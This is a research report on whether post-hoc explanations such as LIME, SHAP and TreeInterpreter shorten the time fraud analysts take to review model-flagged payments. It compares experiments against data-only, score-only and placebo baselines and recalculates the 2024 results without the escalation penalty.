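# Do post-hoc explanations speed up human review of model-flagged cases? Evidence from controlled decision-time experiments

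## Flagged cases, risk scores and local explanations

Online retailers, financial firms and health-care organisations often use a statistical model to sort incoming cases by risk. Software settles the clear cases, and people decide the rest. A flagged case is a transaction, alert, post or file that the model has marked for a human decision, and an analyst is anyone who makes that decision. Many review screens also explain the model's score with a short list of the features that pushed it up or down. This report covers the evidence on whether that list speeds up the review, as researchers have expected.

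Post-hoc explanations mostly don't speed up review in payment fraud, where the most closely linked experiments are. Comparing analysts who see the risk score and an explanation with analysts who see only the score isolates the explanation's effect. On that comparison, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) found no significant difference in decision time. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) found that two of three explanation methods slowed analysts by about 15 seconds a case. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of one popular method and found no reliable gain from any of them.

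### A review queue at an online merchant

The 2021 and 2024 studies used the payment queue of the same large online merchant, whose name the researchers withheld. Its model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and its risk scores run from 0 to 1000. The merchant's system automatically approves transactions that score below 500 (82.1 percent of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2 percent). Scores between the two thresholds form the review band, where the model is too uncertain for an automatic decision, so these transactions go to analysts. Merchant-specific rules also flag transactions outside the band for analysts to review, and these make up 6.2 percent of the dataset.

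A few seconds per case add up in a queue of this size. The dataset holds 231,362 transactions from eight weeks in late 2019. If that was the merchant's full traffic, the two thresholds left about 34,000 transactions undecided, and ten extra seconds on each would add more than 90 hours of work.

The band also contains the hard cases, because transactions that the model can confidently classify as safe or fraudulent have already left the queue. Analysts therefore spend the day on transactions for which the score is relatively uninformative. Most of these are legitimate purchases. In the 2024 experiment, about 15 percent of the transactions were fraudulent.

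For each flagged transaction, the analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items ordered, technical details such as the browser and IP address location, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the transaction, which brings in revenue but may let a fraud through, or reject it, which may turn away a real customer. The analyst can also escalate the case to a senior analyst, who may do further research or contact the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe escalation as much more likely to end in the right decision, but time-consuming.

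### What an explanation of a score contains

A local post-hoc explanation is an account of one prediction, made after training by a separate method. It is local because it covers only that prediction, such as one transaction's score, and may not describe how the model behaves elsewhere. "Post-hoc" means that the model itself stays unchanged, which is often a practical necessity. Jesus and colleagues did not have permission to alter the merchant's production model, so they could only test explanations that could be added without changing it.

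*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates local explanations with a medical example. A model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache in green, as symptoms that support the prediction, and the absence of fatigue in red, as evidence against it. A doctor can use this list, along with knowledge of flu that the model lacks, to judge whether to trust the prediction.

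The fraud studies used three methods to produce such lists: LIME, SHAP (mainly in a fast version for trees, TreeSHAP) and TreeInterpreter. All of them break a score down into a sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the general form as

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where $M$ is the number of features, $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_i$ is the contribution of that feature, and $\phi_0$ is a starting value that applies before any feature comes in. A positive $\phi_i$ pushes the risk score up and a negative one pulls it down. The disagreement between the methods is about how to find the contributions.

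### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works with any model because it only needs to run the model on new inputs and collect the outputs.

The procedure starts with the flagged case and generates thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of features changed or switched off. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores. It then gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, using $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between copy and original and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls away. The last step fits a linear model to the weighted scores. It looks for coefficients $w$ that make

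$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible, where $f(z)$ is the model's score for the copy and $z'$ records which features the copy kept. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the list short, and the coefficients that survive are the explanation.

The result is a linear approximation to a model that may be far from linear. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that sampling the altered copies at random also introduces uncertainty, so a second run on the same transaction can give a somewhat different list. Jesus and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the random seed and using 5,000 altered copies per case.

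### SHAP and TreeSHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses Shapley values from cooperative game theory, which divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the case's score and the model's average score.

Let $v(S)$ be the score that one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the set $S$. Adding feature $i$ changes the expected score by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The size of this change usually depends on which features are already in the set, so the method averages over every order in which the features could arrive:

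$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all $d$ features. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Two features are enough to see it work. Suppose that A is a mismatch between the shipping and billing addresses, and B is an account opened today. With neither feature known, the model's expected fraud score is 0.10 (on a scale from 0 to 1). With A alone it is 0.40, with B alone 0.20, and with both 0.60. There are two possible orders:

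| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.15 |

So A contributes 0.35 and B contributes 0.15. With the starting value of 0.10, they add up to 0.60, the score being explained. A and B also interact. Separately, they would add 0.30 and 0.10, but together they add 0.50. The Shapley rule splits the extra 0.10 equally, 0.05 to each.

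Lundberg and Lee give a theoretical reason to prefer this rule. They show that it is the only additive method in which the contributions sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. However, the proof depends on what it means for a feature to be "absent", which can be defined in several ways. One can replace the absent feature with a fixed value such as zero, draw its value from the whole dataset, or draw it only from cases that resemble this one in the known features. Each choice produces different contributions, which is why Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had eight versions to compare.

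The other difficulty is computation, because the formula runs over every subset of features. The merchant's model had 111 features, which makes more than $10^{33}$ subsets. General-purpose SHAP methods therefore use a sample of subsets, which introduces some error.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a faster method that uses the structure of decision trees to compute Shapley values exactly. At a split on a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that the case would take. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. It covers all subsets of features in a single pass by tracking what proportion of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf. The paper reports that TreeSHAP explained one prediction of a model with 1,000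 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that the exact calculation has no sampling variability, so the same transaction gives the same list every time.

### TreeInterpreter

TreeInterpreter is a small software package by Ando Saabas. His blog post *Why model interpretation?* opens with an analyst who wants to know why a credit card company's random forest marked a transaction as fraudulent, which is almost exactly the situation in the fraud studies.

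TreeInterpreter calculates feature contributions directly from the trees. Every point in a decision tree, including the intermediate ones, has an average outcome for the training cases that reached it. The case being explained starts at the root, where the average covers the whole training set, and moves down to a leaf. The average changes at each split, and TreeInterpreter attributes the change to the feature tested there. Adding up the changes for each feature gives its contribution in one tree, and averaging over the trees gives its contribution in the forest. The package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, gives the formula as prediction = bias + feature contributions, where the bias is the average at the root.

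This is quick and easy to follow, but it uses only one order of arrival per tree, the order of the splits. In the two-feature example, the score is 0.60 whichever feature the tree splits on first, but the contributions differ. If the tree splits on the address mismatch first, TreeInterpreter gives A 0.30 and B 0.20, as in the first row of the table. If it splits on the account's age first, A gets 0.40 and B gets 0.10.

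Because TreeInterpreter's contributions depend on split order, a feature's contribution can fall when the model relies on it more. Lundberg and colleagues showed this with a small disease model in which the risk is 80 if a patient has both fever and cough and 0 otherwise. The tree splits on fever first, and for a patient with both symptoms, TreeInterpreter attributes 20 points to fever and 40 to cough. They then raised the risk by 10 points for everyone with a cough, which made the tree split on cough first. TreeInterpreter's contribution for cough fell from 40 to 25, while TreeSHAP's rose from 30 to 35.

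The explanation methods produce different feature lists. When Jesus and colleagues compared the top six features for each transaction, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53 percent of them, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5 percent. Whether these differences affect someone reviewing payments is a separate question.

### From contributions to the analyst's screen

111 contributions were too many for an analyst to use, so the 2021 and 2024 experiments showed only the six largest in absolute value. In the 2021 study, the researchers sorted these six by size and replaced internal feature names with short descriptions in ordinary language. They also made values easier to read, so a time in seconds could become a number of days. Green marked features that pushed the score towards "legitimate", and red marked those that pushed it towards "fraud". LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter explanations all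 used the same format so that analysts couldn't favour a method for its appearance.

Here is an invented transaction with a score of 545, from a model whose starting value is 460:

| Feature in plain language | Contribution | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping address differs from billing address | +58 | red |
| Account is four years old | −37 | green |
| Last purchase was three minutes ago | +31 | red |
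| IP address is in the billing country | −22 | green |
| Order contains gift cards | +17 | red |
| First order to this shipping address | +12 | red |

The six rows add up to 59, which brings the score to 519. The missing 26 points come from the 105 features that the list leaves out, and with those included, the contributions account for the score exactly. Several of the rows also repeat information the analyst could already find elsewhere on the page.

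In the 2024 study, this list appeared in a panel below the transaction details. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reproduces the layout with sample data: the score at the top left, the decision buttons, the transaction details, and the explanation as an additional component. The 2026 study instead used a bar chart of four features and automatically generated sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high", so its results are about a somewhat different kind of explanation.

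### Why the list might save time, or cost it

An analyst who opens a transaction has a long page to read and doesn't know which field will settle the case. Jesus and colleagues expected explanations to speed up decisions by pointing people to the information that most affected the model's score. Amarasinghe and colleagues started with a similar hypothesis and thought explanations might also help analysts confirm or override the score. In the invented case above, the analyst would go straight to the two addresses, perhaps notice that the customer is sending a present to someone with the same surname, and approve the order without reading much else.

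The argument against is that the list is one more thing to read. The same team came round to this view after seeing their data. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), a longer version of the study, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues concluded that the explanations "simply added additional elements on the interface" for analysts to spend time on. The six lines are quick to read but take longer to check, and at least some analysts went back to the transaction to confirm the values in the list.

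Both arguments can be true, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. An explanation saves time only if the analyst skips enough of the page to make up for reading and checking the list. This condition is hard to meet because the list shows what moved the score, which may not be what determines whether the payment is fraudulent. A mismatch is especially likely in the review band, which contains the cases the model could not settle with the same information. An analyst who suspects a mismatch will read the whole page anyway, so the list only adds work.

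### Three kinds of evaluation

Much of the research on explanations doesn't measure review time. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's 2017 classification helps identify which studies can show whether explanations speed up review.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses computation, without human participants, to test properties of an explanation, such as how closely it matches the model or how stable it is when the input changes slightly. The fever-and-cough comparison and the running times for TreeSHAP are examples. Such tests can establish that one method is more consistent than another, but they cannot measure how long people take to read an explanation.

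In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. Lundberg and colleagues ran one such evaluation on their disease model. They showed the tree to 34 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also the SHAP answer. Researchers could time a task like this, but they would learn little about how long a professional takes to review a page of payment records and choose among three possible decisions.

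In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do their real task in the setting where the explanation would be used. Only this kind of evaluation measures the review itself. The 2021 and 2024 fraud studies both aimed for it, using real transactions, the merchant's own model and professional analysts. The 2026 study is a mixture, with five professional fraud analysts among its 37 participants and cases from a real fraud dataset and four public datasets on subjects such as credit and maternal health.

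The drawback of application-grounded work is that it takes up experts' time. Chen and Talwalkar recall that the fraud analysts had to interrupt their regular work to participate, and suggest using less demanding evaluations first to narrow down the methods worth testing. Experts are also scarce. The 2021 experiment and its 2024 repeat used the same three analysts because no others were available for that queue.

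## Choosing the comparison: the 2021 fraud-analyst experiment

Whether an explanation makes review faster depends on what the analyst would see without it, which could be the transaction alone or the transaction and the model's score. Decision-time experiments therefore test several versions of the screen, called arms, and compare the average time analysts take to decide one case in each arm.

### What each baseline measures

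In a data-only arm, analysts see the case but neither the score nor an explanation. If analysts who see both the score and an explanation decide faster than analysts in this arm, the score alone could account for the difference. In a score-only arm, analysts see the case and the score, so comparing them with analysts who also see an explanation isolates the explanation's effect on decision time.

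A third kind of baseline uses a placebo explanation, a display that looks like an explanation but lists random or irrelevant features. Amarasinghe and colleagues included two placebo arms in 2024. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed details that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address. They reasoned that any list might change how analysts approach the task, perhaps by making them think harder. If a real explanation and a placebo lead to the same decision times, the content of the explanation has not affected speed.

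| Baseline | What analysts see | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | The case | Do the score and the explanation together save time? |
| Score only | The case and the score | Does adding an explanation to the score save time? |
| Placebo | The case, the score and a meaningless list | Does the content of the explanation save time? |

The answers are linked. If $T$ is the mean decision time in an arm, then

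$$T_{\text{expl}} - T_{\text{data}} = (T_{\text{score}} - T_{\text{data}}) + (T_{\text{placebo}} - T_{\text{score}}) + (T_{\text{expl}} - T_{\text{placebo}})$$

An experiment with only a data-only baseline measures the total difference on the left side. The right side splits that difference into the effects of the score, of having any list on the screen, and of the list's contents. The total can be a large saving even when the explanation adds time, provided that the score saves more time than the explanation adds.

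### An anaesthesia trial without a score-only arm

A medical experiment illustrates the problem with leaving out the score-only arm. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017; final journal version 2018), Lundberg, Nair and colleagues tested Prescience, a system that predicts hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen.

Prescience displays a risk and explains it with Shapley values. In one example, the odds of hypoxaemia were 2.4 times normal. In the explanation, a high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, other factors by 1.2 and a normal pulse by 0.75.

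The researchers replayed recorded operations on a web page for five practising anaesthesiologists. In 198 tasks, the anaesthesiologists estimated a patient's risk before surgery, and in another 523 they estimated the risk over the next five minutes of an operation. The researchers split the tasks in half. Three anaesthesiologists had Prescience's help on one half, and the other two had it on the other half, so nobody did the same task both with and without help. The tasks came in random order.

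The outcome was the accuracy of the risk estimates, measured by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is roughly the probability that a case with hypoxaemia gets a higher estimate than a case without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Task | Anaesthesiologists alone | With Prescience's help | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

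Both improvements were highly significant. However, Prescience always showed the risk and the explanation together. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise the trial because, without a comparison to the prediction alone, it provides no evidence that the explanations added anything. The original paper's methods section confirms that in the unassisted half, the anaesthesiologists had the same patient data but no output from Prescience.

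The last column of the table strengthens the criticism. An anaesthesiologist who ignored every explanation and copied the displayed risk would have scored 0.83 before surgery, better than the assisted group's 0.76. The displayed risk alone could therefore account for the whole improvement. Lundberg and colleagues observe that when the anaesthesiologists departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have led some of them to trust a good prediction, or given them reasons to doubt it. Only an arm that showed the score without explanations could separate these possibilities.

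The trial supports the researchers' main claim that predictions and explanations together improve anaesthesiologists' estimates. It provides no evidence that explanations improve accuracy by themselves, and none about speed, since the paper reports no decision times.

### Three analysts and 1,300 transactions

Jesus and colleagues included a score-only stage. Their procedure, XAI Test (XAI stands for "explainable AI"), requires at least three stages, each giving people more information than the last. In the fraud experiment, the analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. Everyone went through the stages in this order, so the analysts had more practice by the time they reached the explanations.

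The participants were three professional fraud analysts with experience of the review system. The researchers used 1,300 real transactions from November 2019, all with scores in the review band and known outcomes. The data-only and score-only arms had 200 transactions each, and each explanation method had 300. The researchers divided each sample equally among the analysts, so that every analyst reviewed 100 transactions per explanation method and a fast analyst couldn't make one method look better. About one transaction in eight went to all three analysts, to measure how often they agreed.

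Two features of this design affect how far its results apply to a working queue. The analysts could only approve or reject a transaction, not escalate it. The researchers also selected transactions so that exactly half were fraudulent, while the real rate is about 15 percent. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may do worse on such a sample.

The 50 percent fraud rate was the same in every arm, so it doesn't obviously favour one arm over another, but it could change the size of the explanation's effect. For example, a list of red features might help an analyst reject a fraudulent payment quickly but add reading time to a legitimate one. A sample with a higher fraud rate than the real queue would then make explanations seem to save more time than they would in that queue.

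The explanation arms also included questions that the control arms did not. After each case with an explanation, the analysts rated whether it had covered the relevant information, helped them decide faster and been useful. An analyst who expects to be asked about the explanation may read it more carefully, which would add time to the explanation arms. Amarasinghe and colleagues removed this difference in 2024 by asking the same questions in every arm.

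Finally, the experiment was small for detecting an effect of a few seconds. Jesus and colleagues chose 200 transactions for each of the first two arms as a compromise with the analysts' availability. They used the results to calculate that 300 per explanation method would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 15, at a 10 percent significance level. They do not give a unit for the 15. It could mean seconds, which would make it about as large as the entire effect of the score, or percentage points of accuracy, in which case the calculation did not concern time. Either way, they did not choose the sample size to detect the small differences that an explanation might make.

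### The mean times against both baselines

The table gives the mean decision times from the 2021 paper and the differences calculated from them. A negative difference means that decisions were faster than in the baseline.

| Arm | Cases | Mean time | Against data only | Against score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 59.50 s | – | +14.89 s (+33.4%) |
| Score only | 200 | 44.61 s | −14.89 s (−25.0%) | – |
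| LIME | 300 | 50.29 s | −9.21 s (−15.5%) | +5.68 s (+12.7%) |
| SHAP | 300 | 45.72 s | −13.78 s (−23.2%) | +1.11 s (+2.5%) |
| TreeInterpreter | 300 | 43.03 s | −16.47 s (−27.7%) | −1.58 s (−3.5%) |

With each of the three explanation methods, analysts were between 15 and 28 percent faster than with data only, and each difference was statistically significant. Compared with score only, the results ranged from about 4 percent faster to 13 percent slower, and none of the differences was significant.

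Most of the apparent benefit came from the score, which cut the average review by 14.89 seconds on its own. Even with TreeInterpreter, the fastest method, the score accounts for about 90 percent of the 16.47 seconds saved. Adding LIME to the score lengthened the average review by 5.68 seconds, which reduced the saving to 9.21 seconds. Across all three explanation methods, the average review took 46.35 seconds, which is 22 percent less than with data only and 4 percent more than with the score only.

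Explanations may affect decision time even though the experiment found no significant difference from score only. With three analysts and a few hundred cases per arm, it could easily have missed a modest gain or loss. Jesus and colleagues call decision time the most volatile of their measures, because distractions and connection problems can affect it. TreeInterpreter's advantage of 1.58 seconds and SHAP's disadvantage of 1.11 seconds are too small to interpret. LIME's difference of 5.68 seconds would matter in a busy queue if it is real, but this experiment can't establish whether it is.

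Analysts were also 7.26 seconds faster with TreeInterpreter than with LIME, a significant difference. The lists looked the same on the screen, so their content may be the reason. LIME's lists used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 89.7 percent of them, so analysts probably learned little from seeing it. TreeInterpreter's lists used 107 features, and the most common one appeared in 45.3 percent of them.

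That comparison doesn't show whether TreeInterpreter's content saved any time. LIME's lists may have slowed the analysts down, and TreeInterpreter's may have been easy to ignore. The 2021 experiment had no placebo arm, which would have helped settle this.

### How one table supports opposite headlines

Jesus and colleagues introduce their results by stating that, where speed matters most, "explanations carry a significant speed up in human decision-making". This is correct relative to the data-only arm, which they say they chose as the baseline so they could measure the effect of each further type of information. But the same five averages could be used to argue that explanations do not speed up review, if the score-only arm were the baseline. The score-only arm is the right baseline for measuring what the explanation adds.

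The researchers predicted that explanations would improve performance over data only "and/or" over the score, so an improvement over either baseline counted as support. They concluded that the decision times supported the hypothesis. This is a weak test because the explanation arms also included the score. The score-only arm was already significantly faster than data only, so an explanation that every analyst ignored would probably have passed.

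The paper's table shows a slightly lower mean time for TreeInterpreter than for score only, but its text states that all three explanation methods were slower, though not significantly. That statement is true of LIME and SHAP, and of the three methods averaged together. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the 2021 results much as the text does, with analysts slowest on data alone, fastest with the score and in between with explanations. The inconsistency makes the result look more uniform than it was, but it doesn't change the conclusion, since none of the differences between the explanation methods and score only was significant.

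The choice of baseline can determine whether explanations appear to save time. If LIME's averages held for all of the merchant's roughly 34,000 undecided transactions from the eight weeks, its explanations would appear to save 87 hours of work compared with the data-only condition but add 54 hours compared with the score-only condition. A manager who saw only the first figure might pay for explanations that slow the team down.

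For an organisation whose analysts already see the score, the score-only arm is the obvious baseline, because the explanation is the only change under consideration. An organisation that shows its analysts no model output may well want to know whether the score and explanation together beat its current screen. It also needs the score-only comparison, because introducing the score alone is simpler and may save as much time.

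The data-only condition is a sufficient baseline when the score and the explanation have to be shown together. A company's rules might forbid unexplained scores, for example, or analysts might refuse to use them. The second case is plausible, since Jesus and colleagues mention mistrust of the model's predictions as one reason for trying explanations. In their experiment, though, the score alone made the analysts faster.

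No arm in the 2021 or 2024 experiments showed an explanation without a score. Such an arm would help to show whether the feature list can partly substitute for the score. An analyst who sees five red features and one green one can guess that the model gave the payment a high risk score, and might decide almost as quickly as someone who sees the number. If so, the explanation could save time for analysts who have no score without saving any for those who do.

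The later fraud studies focused more on the effect of the explanation itself. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared their eight versions of SHAP with a no-explanation control, over 3,735 reviews in total. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the score-only arm as the control for their main hypothesis and increased every arm to 500 transactions.

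## Defining decision time: the 2024 repeat with escalations

In the 2024 experiment, reviews took an average of 79.2 seconds when analysts saw only the transaction data. About 35 of those seconds are an allowance for the work that a senior analyst would later do on escalated cases. Any definition of decision time involves several choices, including whether to count such work, and in this experiment that choice changes the size of nearly every result.

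### Starting and stopping the clock

The simplest rule is to measure the time from when a case appears until the analyst submits a decision. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for clinical decisions, used this rule. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) similarly measured from the start of a task until an estimate was submitted. The measured time includes everything people do with an explanation, such as reading it, checking it and deciding to ignore it.

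Starting the clock later can exclude time spent reading the explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that appeared on the screen word by word. The clock started when the prediction appeared for participants who saw only a prediction, and when the explanation was complete for the others. Anyone who read along had therefore done much of the reading before timing began. This biases the comparison in favour of the explanations, but responses were still much slower with the most persuasive version.

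Page loading is a smaller version of the same problem. If the clock starts when the analyst clicks on a case, decision time includes the wait for the page, which matters if explanations make pages slower. LIME runs thousands of altered copies of a case through the model, and this could cause a noticeable delay if the software did it only when an analyst opened the case. Preparing the explanations in advance would avoid the delay.

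A timer that stops late also counts time spent on other activities. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), the page timer ran while participants entered their ratings, and they could switch to another browser tab while it was running. With explanations, the median page time rose only from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds in the main sample of 128. In a validation sample of 63, the same instrument recorded increases of 80 to 158 percent, depending on the scenario. The researchers had decided beforehand not to treat page time as a measure of mental effort, and they did not explain the discrepancy.

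Extra time that is the same in every arm, such as ten seconds of questions after each case, leaves the differences in seconds between arms unchanged, though it shrinks the percentage differences. The 2021 fraud experiment is more worrying because its three questions followed only the cases with explanations. The timer probably stopped at the decision, before the questions, but the paper does not say so. If it kept running and the questions took five seconds per case, subtracting that time would put LIME about level with the score-only arm and make SHAP and TreeInterpreter about 4 and 7 seconds faster than that arm, respectively. The 2021 result would then mildly support explanations.

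### Interruptions and very long reviews

If an analyst answers the phone with a case open, the recorded decision time includes the call. One ten-minute interruption among the 200 score-only cases in 2021 would have raised that arm's average by 3 seconds, more than enough to create TreeInterpreter's apparent advantage of 1.58 seconds.

Researchers can delete long review times, cap them or use a statistic that they affect less, such as the median. Suppose nine reviews take 40 seconds each and one takes ten minutes. The mean is 96 seconds. Deleting reviews over two minutes lowers it to 40 seconds, and capping the long review at two minutes lowers it to 48. The median is 40 seconds without deleting or capping anything.

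*Fool Me Once?* removed the 5.1 percent of cases that took more than two minutes, treating those times as likely interruptions. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), which tested explanations of software that learns by trial and error, capped times at 60 seconds per question in a plot of time against accuracy.

Both methods are risky because a long record may be a hard case. If an explanation makes more reviews run past two minutes, deleting those reviews hides part of the slowdown. A cut-off also has to come before any escalation penalty, because the added 600 seconds put a review over two minutes however quickly the analyst worked.

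### What the fraud studies report

| Choice | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and stop | Not defined | Not defined | Timestamps logged, but start and stop not defined |
| Page loading | Connection problems mentioned, no rule | No rule | No rule |
| Interruptions | Distractions mentioned, no rule | No rule | No cut-off, but logarithms of times and separate estimates for fast and slow reviews |
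| Questions about each case | Only in explanation arms | In every arm | Ratings of confidence and clarity |
| Escalated cases | No option to escalate | 600 seconds added | No option to escalate |

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, call decision time more straightforward to measure than correctness, but they do not define what started or stopped the timer. They asked the same questions in every arm, so the time spent answering is unlikely to have favoured one arm. However, one question asked which pieces of data had informed the decision, and it might have taken slightly longer to answer with an explanation on the screen.

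Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used the analysis least affected by interruptions. They analysed the logarithm of decision time, which reduces the influence of extreme values, and estimated effects separately for very quick, typical and very slow reviews, so one interrupted case has little effect on the estimate for a typical review. However, they asked people to rate the clarity of explanations, which the control arm did not have. If the timer included the ratings, rating could have added a little time to the explanation arms.

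None of this shows that the clocks were faulty. The missing rules matter most for differences of a few seconds, such as those in the 2021 study. The 2024 differences are larger, and the researchers did report the most important choice behind them, the escalation penalty.

### The 2024 experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the merchant, the model and the three analysts from 2021, but used the real fraud rate and let analysts escalate transactions. Each of the seven arms had 500 transactions that the analysts had not seen before. The analysts did the reviews alongside their regular work, for a few hours a week.

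With only three analysts, the researchers could not give each arm its own group, so they randomly assigned transactions to arms instead. All three analysts worked through the same sequence of stages as in 2021.

Both placebo arms used the same format as the real explanations. The random arm drew its features from the model's own inputs, so its lists looked plausible. The irrelevant arm used 28 kinds of accurate but useless detail, such as the number of cents in the price or the length of the email address before the @ sign. In both arms, the researchers assigned the colours at random. They also mixed the two arms so that analysts wouldn't see one irrelevant list after another and approach the task differently.

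These are the published mean times, with the differences from the score-only arm:

| Arm | Mean time | Against score only |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 s | +27.9 s |
| Score only | 51.3 s | – |
| TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | +16.0 s |
| TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | +14.3 s |
| LIME | 57.7 s | +6.4 s |
| Random list | 56.3 s | +5.0 s |
| Irrelevant list | 62.2 s | +10.9 s |

Analysts were fastest with the score alone, and every kind of list slowed them down. In linear regressions that adjusted for the analyst and the transaction's value, the score reduced decision time by an estimated 27.9 seconds, while TreeSHAP added 15.85 seconds and TreeInterpreter added 14.24. These three effects were statistically significant before any correction for multiple comparisons, but LIME's was not.

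The regression estimates are almost identical to the simple differences in the table. One analyst was much faster than the other two, but all three showed the same pattern across arms, so that analyst's speed does not explain the result.

### Taking out the 600 seconds

The published mean decision times include the time analysts spent on each case plus a 600-second penalty for each escalated transaction, to represent the senior analyst's work. The researchers chose the size of the penalty after talking to the analysts at the end of the experiment. They also assumed that the senior analyst always reached the right decision.

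The published escalation rates make it possible to remove the penalty. If $T$ is the published mean and $e$ is the share of cases that analysts escalated, the average time before the penalty is

$$R = T - 600e$$

In the data-only arm, analysts escalated 5.9 percent of transactions. The penalty therefore added $600 \times 0.059 = 35.4$ seconds to the average, leaving 43.8 seconds. The same calculation for every arm gives:

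| Arm | Escalated | Added by penalty | Time without penalty | Against score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 5.9% | 35.4 s | 43.8 s | +5.7 s |
| Score only | 2.2% | 13.2 s | 38.1 s | – |
| TreeSHAP | 3.2% | 19.2 s | 48.1 s | +10.0 s |
| TreeInterpreter | 2.8% | 16.8 s | 48.8 s | +10.7 s |
| LIME | 2.6% | 15.6 s | 42.1 s | +4.0 s |
| Random list | 1.2% | 7.2 s | 49.1 s | +11.0 s |
| Irrelevant list | 1.6% | 9.6 s | 52.6 s | +14.5 s |

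The last three columns are calculated from the published figures; the researchers did not report them. Because the escalation rates are rounded, each calculated time could be off by about a third of a second.

The benefit of the score shrinks the most, from 27.9 seconds to 5.7. The other 22.2 seconds, about 80 percent of the published saving, come from the drop in escalations. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that fewer escalations contributed significantly to the faster decisions, but they do not give the share. The regression estimate for the score must also include the penalty, since it equals the published difference.

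This changes the comparison with 2021, when Jesus and colleagues gave analysts no option to escalate and the score saved 14.89 seconds. Going by the published averages, the score's benefit nearly doubled in the more realistic experiment, but without the penalty it fell by more than half. The two experiments still aren't fully comparable, because an analyst who can escalate a hard case may stop reading it sooner. Separate averages for escalated and decided cases would help, but the 2024 paper reports only one average per arm.

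The slowdown from explanations is more robust. TreeSHAP still adds about 10 seconds per case and TreeInterpreter about 11, each more than a quarter of the 38.1 seconds a review took with the score alone. LIME's slowdown falls to 4 seconds.

Removing the penalty also weakens the case for explanations over data alone. In the published averages, analysts with the score and a TreeSHAP explanation were 11.9 seconds faster than analysts with only the data. Without the penalty, they were 4.3 seconds slower. The result also reversed for TreeInterpreter, while analysts with LIME were still faster, but by only 1.7 seconds. In the 2024 experiment, support for the 2021 claim that explanations speed up review relative to data alone therefore comes mostly from counting escalations as time.

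### When to count the senior analyst's time

A manager who has to staff the whole review process should include escalations when measuring decision time. Otherwise, a screen that encouraged analysts to escalate every difficult case would look efficient while the senior analysts fell behind.

The two kinds of work are still worth separating because different people do them. If the experiment's averages held for all of the merchant's roughly 34,000 undecided transactions, showing the score would save about 54 hours of analysts' time and 210 hours of senior analysts' time. Also showing TreeSHAP explanations would then add about 94 hours for analysts and 57 for senior analysts. An organisation with plenty of analysts but too few senior ones would care most about the senior analysts' hours.

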